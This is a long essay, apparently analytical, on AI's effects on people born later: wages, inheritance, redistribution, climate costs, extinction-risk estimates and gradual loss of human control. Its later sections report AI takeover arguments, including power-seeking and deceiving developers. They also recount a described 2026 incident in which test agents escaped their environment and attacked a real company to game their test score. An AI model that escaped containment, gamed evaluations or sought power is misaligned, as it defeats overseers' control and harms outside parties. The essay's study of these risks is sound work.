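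Life satisfaction is a judgement, and people's daily moods could respond differently to income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later questioned more than 33,000 working Americans at random moments through their phones and found no such plateau. The two sides then analysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In their 2023 paper, the unhappiest fifth or so of people gained from income only up to about $100,000. For most others happiness kept rising, and for the happiest 30% it rose even faster above that level. The earlier survey had mostly measured unhappiness, because its questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. A plausible explanation for the 2023 result is that money relieves some kinds of misery but cannot do much about grief or depression. But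 the study compares people within one country, so it can't refute Easterlin's claim about what happens when everybody gets richer together.

On the more favourable view, where each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the extra 19% of output in 2060 would be worth about a quarter of a doubling. Even a tenfold rise is only about 3.3 doublings. Much depends on who receives the money. It would do far more in poor countries, because $2,000 would double an average income in sub-Saharan Africa but add less than 3% to an American one.

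AI might also weaken the connection between income and welfare. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants that they helped create. People would spend more and get what they asked for, but their lives might not improve.

### Why health may matter more than consumption

An extra healthy year gives a person everything that makes a year worth living, while extra consumption improves years they would have lived anyway, with diminishing returns. In a rough calculation of the difference, Jones values a life at $10 million, a common American figure that economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Spread over forty remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about three times what the average American produces annually.

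Suppose 1% more consumption for a year adds 0.01 units of welfare. A year of life is then worth about 3 units, and an eighty-year life about 240. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, doubling consumption for life adds about 0.69 units a year and brings the total to 295. About 18.5 more healthy years at today's consumption would have the same effect. Doubling the lifespan to 160 years would bring the total to 480. These figures depend heavily on the $10 million value, but even with a much lower value, a longer life would still be worth a lot of consumption.

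Relief from illness also avoids part of Easterlin's problem. People may care whether their neighbours earn more, but someone whose chronic pain disappears is better off even if everyone else's does too. Amodei thinks mental health affects well-being more directly than physical health, which fits the finding that high incomes do little for the unhappiest people. If he is even half right about mental illness, relief from it could benefit people more than any of the forecast economic growth.

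If the Earth can support only ten billion people at a time, doubling everyone's lifespan halves the number born in each century, so the total number of years lived stays the same. Longer lives would still mean less bereavement and a smaller share of life spent growing up or dying, but the gain in total welfare, which is what matters on an impersonal view, would be much smaller than the gain to each person.

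### Protection against other dangers

Advanced AI might also help people born later by preventing some disasters before or during their lives. Pandemics are the clearest case. Amodei thinks technology like that behind the mRNA vaccines could lead to vaccines against almost anything, and he argues that regulators could have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Getting the vaccines seven months earlier would have saved a great many lives. He also expects AI to make it cheaper to limit climate change, although data centres use a lot of electricity.

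AI that helps researchers design vaccines could also help someone design a virus. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. Stopping an epidemic means detecting it early, finding a vaccine, making billions of doses and persuading people to take them. AI can make finding a vaccine much faster without helping much with the other steps. Simple defences such as better masks and air filters would help against any airborne virus, natural or designed, and governments could provide them without waiting for advanced AI.

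There is even less reason to hope that AI will protect future generations from war. Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI will inherently favour peace or democracy, and notes that it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. A country that feared falling behind might become more willing to strike first.

The value of protection also depends on timing. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and that advanced AI would halve it. Over a century, that would lower the total risk from about 9.5% to 4.9%, a very large benefit. Waiting twenty years for safer AI would give up only about one percentage point of that reduction. The case against waiting would be stronger if the other dangers were growing quickly, as Bostrom expects, but AI may be partly why they grow.

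## Would people born later share in the wealth?

Most people start life owning nothing except their future labour. If advanced AI made the economy ten times larger but employers no longer needed people, a child born without assets might get almost none of the increase. Economists divide national income into labour's share, which is mostly wages, and capital's share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings and companies. Trammell and Patel (2025) write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital's share in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. They expect it to approach 100% once AI and robots can do all the work.

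### A child born without assets

Suppose average income is $80,000 a year, everyone earns the same wage, and labour's share of income is 60%. A child who grows up without assets will earn $48,000 a year. A child who inherits an average portion of the country's capital will receive the same wage plus $32,000 from that capital, so her income will be about 1.7 times as high.

Now suppose that labour's share is 5% and average income is still $80,000. The child without assets earns $4,000, while the heir still gets $80,000, twenty times as much. Catching up by saving also becomes much harder. A worker who saves a tenth of a $48,000 wage for forty years at 5% interest ends up with about $580,000, but on a $4,000 wage she would have about $48,000.

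Economic growth could make up for this. If labour's share stayed at 5%, output would have to grow twelvefold for the child to earn $48,000 again. That would take about 125 years at the usual 2% a year. It would take about 15 years at 18% a year, the rate in some models of full automation, but labour's share doesn't stay at 5% in those models.

### What automation does to wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how automation can first raise wages and then lower them. People can do every task in their model, while machines can do only the simpler ones, up to a limit that rises over time. As in the example of weak links in the previous section, more of one task is a poor substitute for less of another. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, and leaving out general productivity, output per worker Y and the wage w are

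Y = 1 / [a²/K + (1 − a)²]

w = Y² · (1 − a)²

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital per worker. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker would. The formulas hold as long as workers are scarcer than machines, which means that K is greater than a/(1 − a). With four units of capital per worker, they give these results:

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
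|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest, so each worker produces more. Later, workers crowd into so few tasks that an extra worker adds little. When 80% of tasks are automated, an extra worker adds only as much as another unit of capital, and wages are back where they started, although output is five times as high. As the economist Paul Krugman recounts, David Ricardo came to a similar conclusion about the machines of his time, that technology that favours capital can lower wages even while it raises output.

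Saving can reverse the fall. If people build up nine units of capital per worker while machines still do 80% of tasks, the wage rises to 3.2. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. But once machines can do everything, more capital no longer raises wages, because a worker's labor is worth only as much as that of the machine that could replace her. With 99 units of capital per worker, output per worker would be 100 and the wage would still be 1.

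Korinek and Suh simulate several paths for automation, starting from a labour share of 66%. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three years. With the paper's parameter values, the wage after the collapse works out at about 36% of the starting wage and stays there while output keeps growing. Labour's share therefore falls towards zero, and the child without assets never catches up by working.

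In another simulation, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse in wages but leaves many tasks that only people can do. Wages start to recover after about nine years. Someone born during the burst would hardly notice it, since she would look for work only after wages had recovered. Full automation would be worse for her than for her parents, who would have had some years of good wages to save from.

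The model can't show who would become poor, because it has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. It also assumes that people will accept machines in every job. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more general framework. In this framework, physical capital needs instructions from people or AI. As long as some essential tasks require people, labour keeps a substantial share of income in the long run, because AI becomes plentiful while people remain scarce. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero. The share going to AI software also falls, because companies can copy the software cheaply, and almost all income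 goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. The framework doesn't predict how quickly this would happen.

### What the labour market shows so far

Young workers are worth watching because people born later will also start work without experience. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, but employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Employers may also have reasons other than AI to hire fewer beginners.

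Other studies have had mixed results. Ruan cites one from 2025 that linked AI to fewer jobs in local labour markets across the United States, and another that linked it to more jobs in Europe before generative AI arrived, mainly in high-skilled occupations. A third found that workers took up chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours barely changed.

Estimates of net job creation are mostly forecasts. Employers surveyed for a January 2025 World Economic Forum report expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs by 2030 and displace 9 million. A net gain of 2 million is tiny compared with a global workforce of more than three billion, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey. We can't infer much from any of this evidence about wages after full automation, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise until shortly before they collapse.

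### Would inheritance decide people's lives?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated more hammers, each hammer became less useful and the workers who could use them became more valuable, so returns fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the hammers, accumulating more of them no longer raises wages, and Piketty's argument begins to hold.

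People own capital much less equally than they earn income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half have about half their wealth in housing, and AI companies have little use for cheap houses.

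Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, rich investors can buy into private companies closed to small savers, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% to 19% since 2000.

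Today a poor child with unusual talent can still overtake a rich one, because money alone is a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. If anyone with enough money could rent thousands of copies of a brilliant AI engineer, talent would no longer give poor children this chance. A child's prospects would then depend almost entirely on how much her parents owned and how much of it they left her. If they spent the family fortune, neither she nor her descendants could earn it back.

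The same would apply to poor countries. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, largely by combining imported machines with their own underused labour. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. Natural resources would not make up for the lost growth, since they provide only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of them.

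*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) replies that labour's share could fall from 60% to 30% and stop there. In the example with an average income of $80,000, the child without assets would then earn $24,000 instead of $4,000. Labour's share would approach zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. Investors would keep adding capital only if returns stayed high enough to reward them for waiting and to replace old equipment. A shortage of land could push returns below that level, and so could rapid progress in AI, which makes last year's chips obsolete.

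Albrecht is right that a falling share needn't fall to zero, but limits on capital don't necessarily protect workers, because wages stay ahead of automation only if capital keeps growing. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slowest scenario, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines.

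In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that inequality itself would be the problem, because if everyone were healthy and a thousand times richer, it would hardly matter that somebody else owned a galaxy. This is a good reply for anyone who cares about absolute living standards, but people also compare their incomes with other people's, and large fortunes can buy political power. The blogger also questions whether humans would keep the capital at all. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, even the heirs of today's rich might end up with very little.

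### Ways to give later people a share

Taxes and transfers are the most direct remedy. With labour's share at 5% and average income still at $80,000, restoring the child's $48,000 would cost $44,000 per person, or 58% of all income from capital. If output had risen tenfold, 6% of national income would pay everyone $48,000, even if nobody earned a wage. Bond and Kremens (2023) favour this kind of tax-funded basic income in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, for an economy in which all income goes to the owners of capital.

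People born later would benefit only if a basic income grew with the economy. A payment of $15,200 is 19% of an average income of $80,000, but would be only 1.9% if average income rose tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to income from capital. The choice of tax also matters, because a tax on the use of AI models might raise a lot of money at first but very little relative to the economy once most income went to physical capital.

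Albrecht warns that taxing capital too early would hurt the workers the tax is meant to help. In the earlier example with 80% of tasks automated, a tax that left four units of capital per worker instead of nine would cut the wage from 3.2 to 1. After full automation, such a tax would not affect the wage, although it would still slow growth. Governments would therefore have good reason to delay heavy capital taxes until then, but by that point capital owners might be powerful enough to block them.

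Owners can also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that with returns of 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the other in about a decade. With returns of 100%, it takes less than a year. They think an effective tax would need international coordination, which would be very hard to achieve.

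A public investment fund could give people born later a claim that grows automatically. If a fund owned a fifth of all capital in the example, its income would be $15,200 per person, or $152,000 after a tenfold rise in output. To keep its fifth, the fund would have to reinvest as large a share of its income as private owners do. If they reinvested half, it could pay out only $7,600 per person at the start. People alive then would be tempted to take the rest. Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help cover a budget deficit.

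Shares granted at birth would make each child an owner. Growiec and colleagues call such schemes universal basic capital and prefer them to transfers because they change who owns the capital, not only who receives income from it. They add that people shouldn't be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. But if a government hands out all the shares to people now alive, later children get only what their parents leave them. To provide for those children, shares would have to return to a common pool when people die, or the government would have to keep buying new ones. Britain gave every baby born from September 2002 a small investment account, but a later government ended the scheme for those born after January 2011.

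Trammell and Patel would pay for grants to children partly by taxing large inheritances. They expect this to reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But if medicine greatly extends lives, there will be few inheritances to tax, and young people could wait a very long time for their parents' wealth.

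A public fund that automatically gives each newborn an equal stake they cannot sell probably offers people born later the most, because they would not have to rely on their parents or on a new grant from each government. The fund would still need protection from politicians and voters who wanted to spend the money sooner, and people whose labour nobody needs may have less power to defend it. National funds also do nothing for children born in other countries, who may be most in need if poor countries stop catching up with rich ones.

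### Climate damage as a cost passed on

People born later will also inherit the climate change caused by today's economic growth. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, estimate this harm by adding AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In one of their two scenarios, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, that growth would slow to 1.8% by 2100. In the other scenario, AI resembles a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

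If AI resembles earlier information technology, it adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 under today's weak climate policies. In the industrial revolution scenario, it adds 0.8°C, bringing total warming to 4.2°C, and yearly emissions in 2100 rise from 61.8 to 111.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes and faster growth in the rest of the economy adds 21.2 billion, while useful applications of AI avoid about 12 billion. AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90% to cancel out its own emissions in this scenario.

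Ye and colleagues express the climate damage from AI, together with the cost of reducing emissions, as a permanent loss of consumption:

| Policy | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Weak carbon pricing | 2.73% | 25.73% |
| Weak carbon pricing, with AI-assisted adaptation | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Best carbon price | 0.58% | 2.47% |
| Best carbon price, with AI-assisted adaptation | 0.28% | 0.99% |

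AI-assisted adaptation, such as better flood warnings, prevents a good part of the climate damage when AI's effect on growth is modest. In the industrial revolution scenario, it prevents very little unless governments also price carbon properly. Under the weak policy, the carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 by 2100. The best price in the industrial revolution scenario is $557 by then.

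Even with weak policies, these costs cancel only about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the slower scenario and a quarter in the faster one, so people would still be richer on average. With the best carbon price, the costs cancel less than 4% of the gains in either scenario. In the model, carbon pricing also makes AI a better investment, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the returns. In the industrial revolution scenario, limiting warming to 2°C raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% to 12.7% of output.

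These averages don't show how income is distributed. A child without assets in a hot, poor country could suffer much of the damage from a warmer climate while the profits from AI go to shareholders elsewhere.

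## How likely is a catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

Cures and higher incomes would not benefit people who are never born because of an existential catastrophe. Some people who build AI think such a catastrophe could easily happen. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of doom below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

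### How it could happen

Misalignment could lead to catastrophe if a very capable system sought power. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computers, and a system can't achieve anything after its developers switch it off. A system with the wrong aim would therefore have reason to gather resources and behave well until nobody could stop it. It might need people to do physical work for it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus.

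People could also cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they ask. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a scenario from the think tank RAND in which humans run the whole operation, making new pathogens in a laboratory and releasing them in several places.

War is another danger, because armies that fear falling behind may hand decisions to systems they don't fully trust. RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. It added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch.

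Even a terrible pandemic or nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild. A hostile AI system could keep working against the survivors, which helps explain why the people with the highest estimates worry mostly about misalignment.

### The argument for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book. Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing aims into it. Nobody can yet read from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation, and many different aims would produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, and gave them a taste for sugar and sex because these helped. Once people had more options, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares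 expect a superintelligent system to end up just as far from what its developers rewarded.

They then argue that hardly any of these strange aims would be best served by keeping humans alive. Even without hating anyone, the system would have other uses for the land and energy that people need. Humans would lose the resulting conflict, even if nobody can say how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without predicting its moves.

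Finally, developers get only one try, because any system they can safely test is too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over is also the first real test of whether their methods work. Soares says "literally everyone on the planet dying" is the most likely outcome.

The last step is hard to answer, because good behaviour from a weak system really is poor evidence about a strong one. But near-certain doom requires every step to be nearly certain. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a similar argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

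| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

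Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, although he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation because splitting any prediction into enough steps makes it look unlikely. He has a point, since people tend to forget how much more likely the later claims become if the earlier ones are true. Raising only the two claims that Carlsmith put at 40% to 80% brings the result to about 21%. Much of the disagreement is about those two claims, which concern how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure.

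### Reasons to think the risk is small

The comparison with evolution may be misleading. Evolution had no foresight, while developers can choose what a system learns from, test it and retrain it when they dislike the result. Dog breeders, with far cruder tools, produced animals that mostly like people. Today's AI systems also do roughly what users ask most of the time. This is encouraging, although a system too weak to gain from defying people would behave the same way whatever its aims.

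Killing everyone would also be very hard. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that building a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one mistake ruins it. If designing molecules on a computer were enough, he said, "drug design would be very easy". An AI system could experiment until it succeeded, but that would take time and laboratories, and people might notice. It would also have to keep the power stations and chip factories it depends on running after the people who maintain them had died.

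These are good reasons to doubt that AI could suddenly kill everyone with a plague. They are less reassuring about an AI takeover that leaves people alive, at least until robots can do their work. They don't apply to a human dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in power forever.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give developers time and many chances to find and correct faults. Their argument is much weaker if AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors.

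Other critics reject the whole debate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that scientific claims must be falsifiable. But researchers can test at least parts of the argument for catastrophic risk, such as whether systems deceive their developers. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that the catastrophe scenarios are science fiction and help AI companies recruit. A recruiting motive may explain some of what companies say, but it doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger.

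### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducted the broadest recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

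The researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the 2023 edition the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But at least three quarters gave 1% or more, and even 1% is a high probability for an event this bad.

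AI Impacts also asks about good outcomes. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. In the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many AI researchers therefore expected future generations to benefit but also saw a real danger of extinction. The balance may have shifted since then, as the median answer to the extinction question doubled in the next edition.

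Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events a year or so ahead, are far less worried than experts. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median expert. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other but hardly changed their estimates.

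Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. If the tournament's gap in risk estimates persists, it must have another cause, such as different views about whether people can control what they build.

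Individual researchers' estimates often attract more attention than surveys, but the researchers are frequently estimating different things. The figures for Hubinger, Irving and Williams below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Paul Christiano's come from a post he wrote in 2023.

| Researcher | Estimate | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
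| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
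| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans have died | Within ten years of powerful AI |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46% beside people who estimated the chance of extinction. Williams's figure is high partly because of the assumption that governments and companies do nothing, while someone with a low estimate may expect them to act.

### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, whereas weather forecasters can learn from thousands of past forecasts. A good record on elections or wars may not carry over to extinction. There is also no obvious way to combine people's guesses. If four experts say 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is about 15% and the median is 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives about 3%.

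Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the December 2024 survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, the date was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. In the 2023 edition, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% from AI in general but 10% from a failure to control AI, even though the first question includes every case covered by the second. Different people answered the two questions, and answers tend to cluster on round numbers, so the difference may mean little. It does suggest that a change from 5% to 10% is not very meaningful.

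The largest effect of wording appeared in a study discussed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. People gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would probably write 0% or 1% on an ordinary survey, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers.

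Estimates can also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question. People who choose to attend such an event are more worried than most. Only about 10% of the researchers that AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous edition for its framing and its links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

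Grace has a good answer to the charge that activists drive the results. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. But this also means many of the estimates come from people who had barely considered the question. Grace describes the numbers as rough estimates that need more serious study.

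Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Several systems solved its problems at gold-medal level that summer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians for all three groups were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had nearly reached that by 8 May, before the survey closed. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work than most forecasters had assumed, which is a reason to raise risk estimates even though it doesn't show that AI itself is more dangerous.

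AI models can't provide an independent estimate either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave language models the AI Impacts question word for word and got the 10% in its title. Because the models were trained on human writing, their answers may largely repeat the human debate.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of the risk, but that doesn't make the risk negligible. Estimates from about 1% to a few tens of percent seem defensible. Nobody knows enough about how future AI systems will behave to justify an estimate as low as 0.01% or as high as 95%.

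### What 2026 added

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the staff running the test. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack, according to the Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* from SMARTmania. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could outwit it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, recounts.

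The incident supports part of the case for doom. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and hundreds of them worked together to do so because it helped them get a better test score. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because that aim was modest, people discovered the attack, and investigators could study the agents' messages afterwards. A Bloomberg analyst warns that OpenAI's newer model may be less transparent, which would make such investigations harder.

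Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before learning of such an incident. If incidents like this are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that will be fine, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate rises to about 12%. The 1.2 ratio seems closer, because careless testing would produce such incidents in either world. An agent that hid its aims for months to gain power would be far stronger evidence.

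Developers' safety reports have also become less reassuring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies can no longer rely on their models being too weak to help, though this doesn't prove that a novice could succeed.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report called the catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research "very low". In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

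METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its report of 5 November estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

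The finding has serious limits. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but without that evidence outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust.

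Humans still direct the work at Anthropic, and even a doubled pace of work may not keep rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers. This would require AI to become capable of a growing share of research tasks and to do the tasks it had already mastered with less and less computing power. Recent trends look fast enough for the first condition but borderline for the second, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

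Systems could improve very quickly and still be aligned, so that 49% isn't a probability of catastrophe. But safety researchers who would have had ten years to prepare for a given level of AI would have only five if progress stayed twice as fast, and even less if it accelerated sharply. People hope to find and fix the faults in each generation of systems before a much stronger one arrives, which depends on having that time.

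## Could people lose control of their future without a catastrophe?

Suppose in 2150 people live to 150 and are ten times as rich as today. AI systems run companies, ministries and armies, and no vote or protest changes what they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this among the ways the future could fail, even though people remain numerous and prosperous. It counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it, so letting AI make most decisions does not qualify if people could still overrule it.

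These people are much better off than people today in health and income. But having no say in their future makes their lives worse on most objective list theories, and on desire theories if they want to run their own affairs. Even a hedonist should worry, because these people's comfort would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power. If each new set of rulers had a 10% chance of withdrawing support, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten would do so.

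### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control of their future without any AI system plotting against them. Humans would gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaced the human participation on which these depend. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, but also without trying, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

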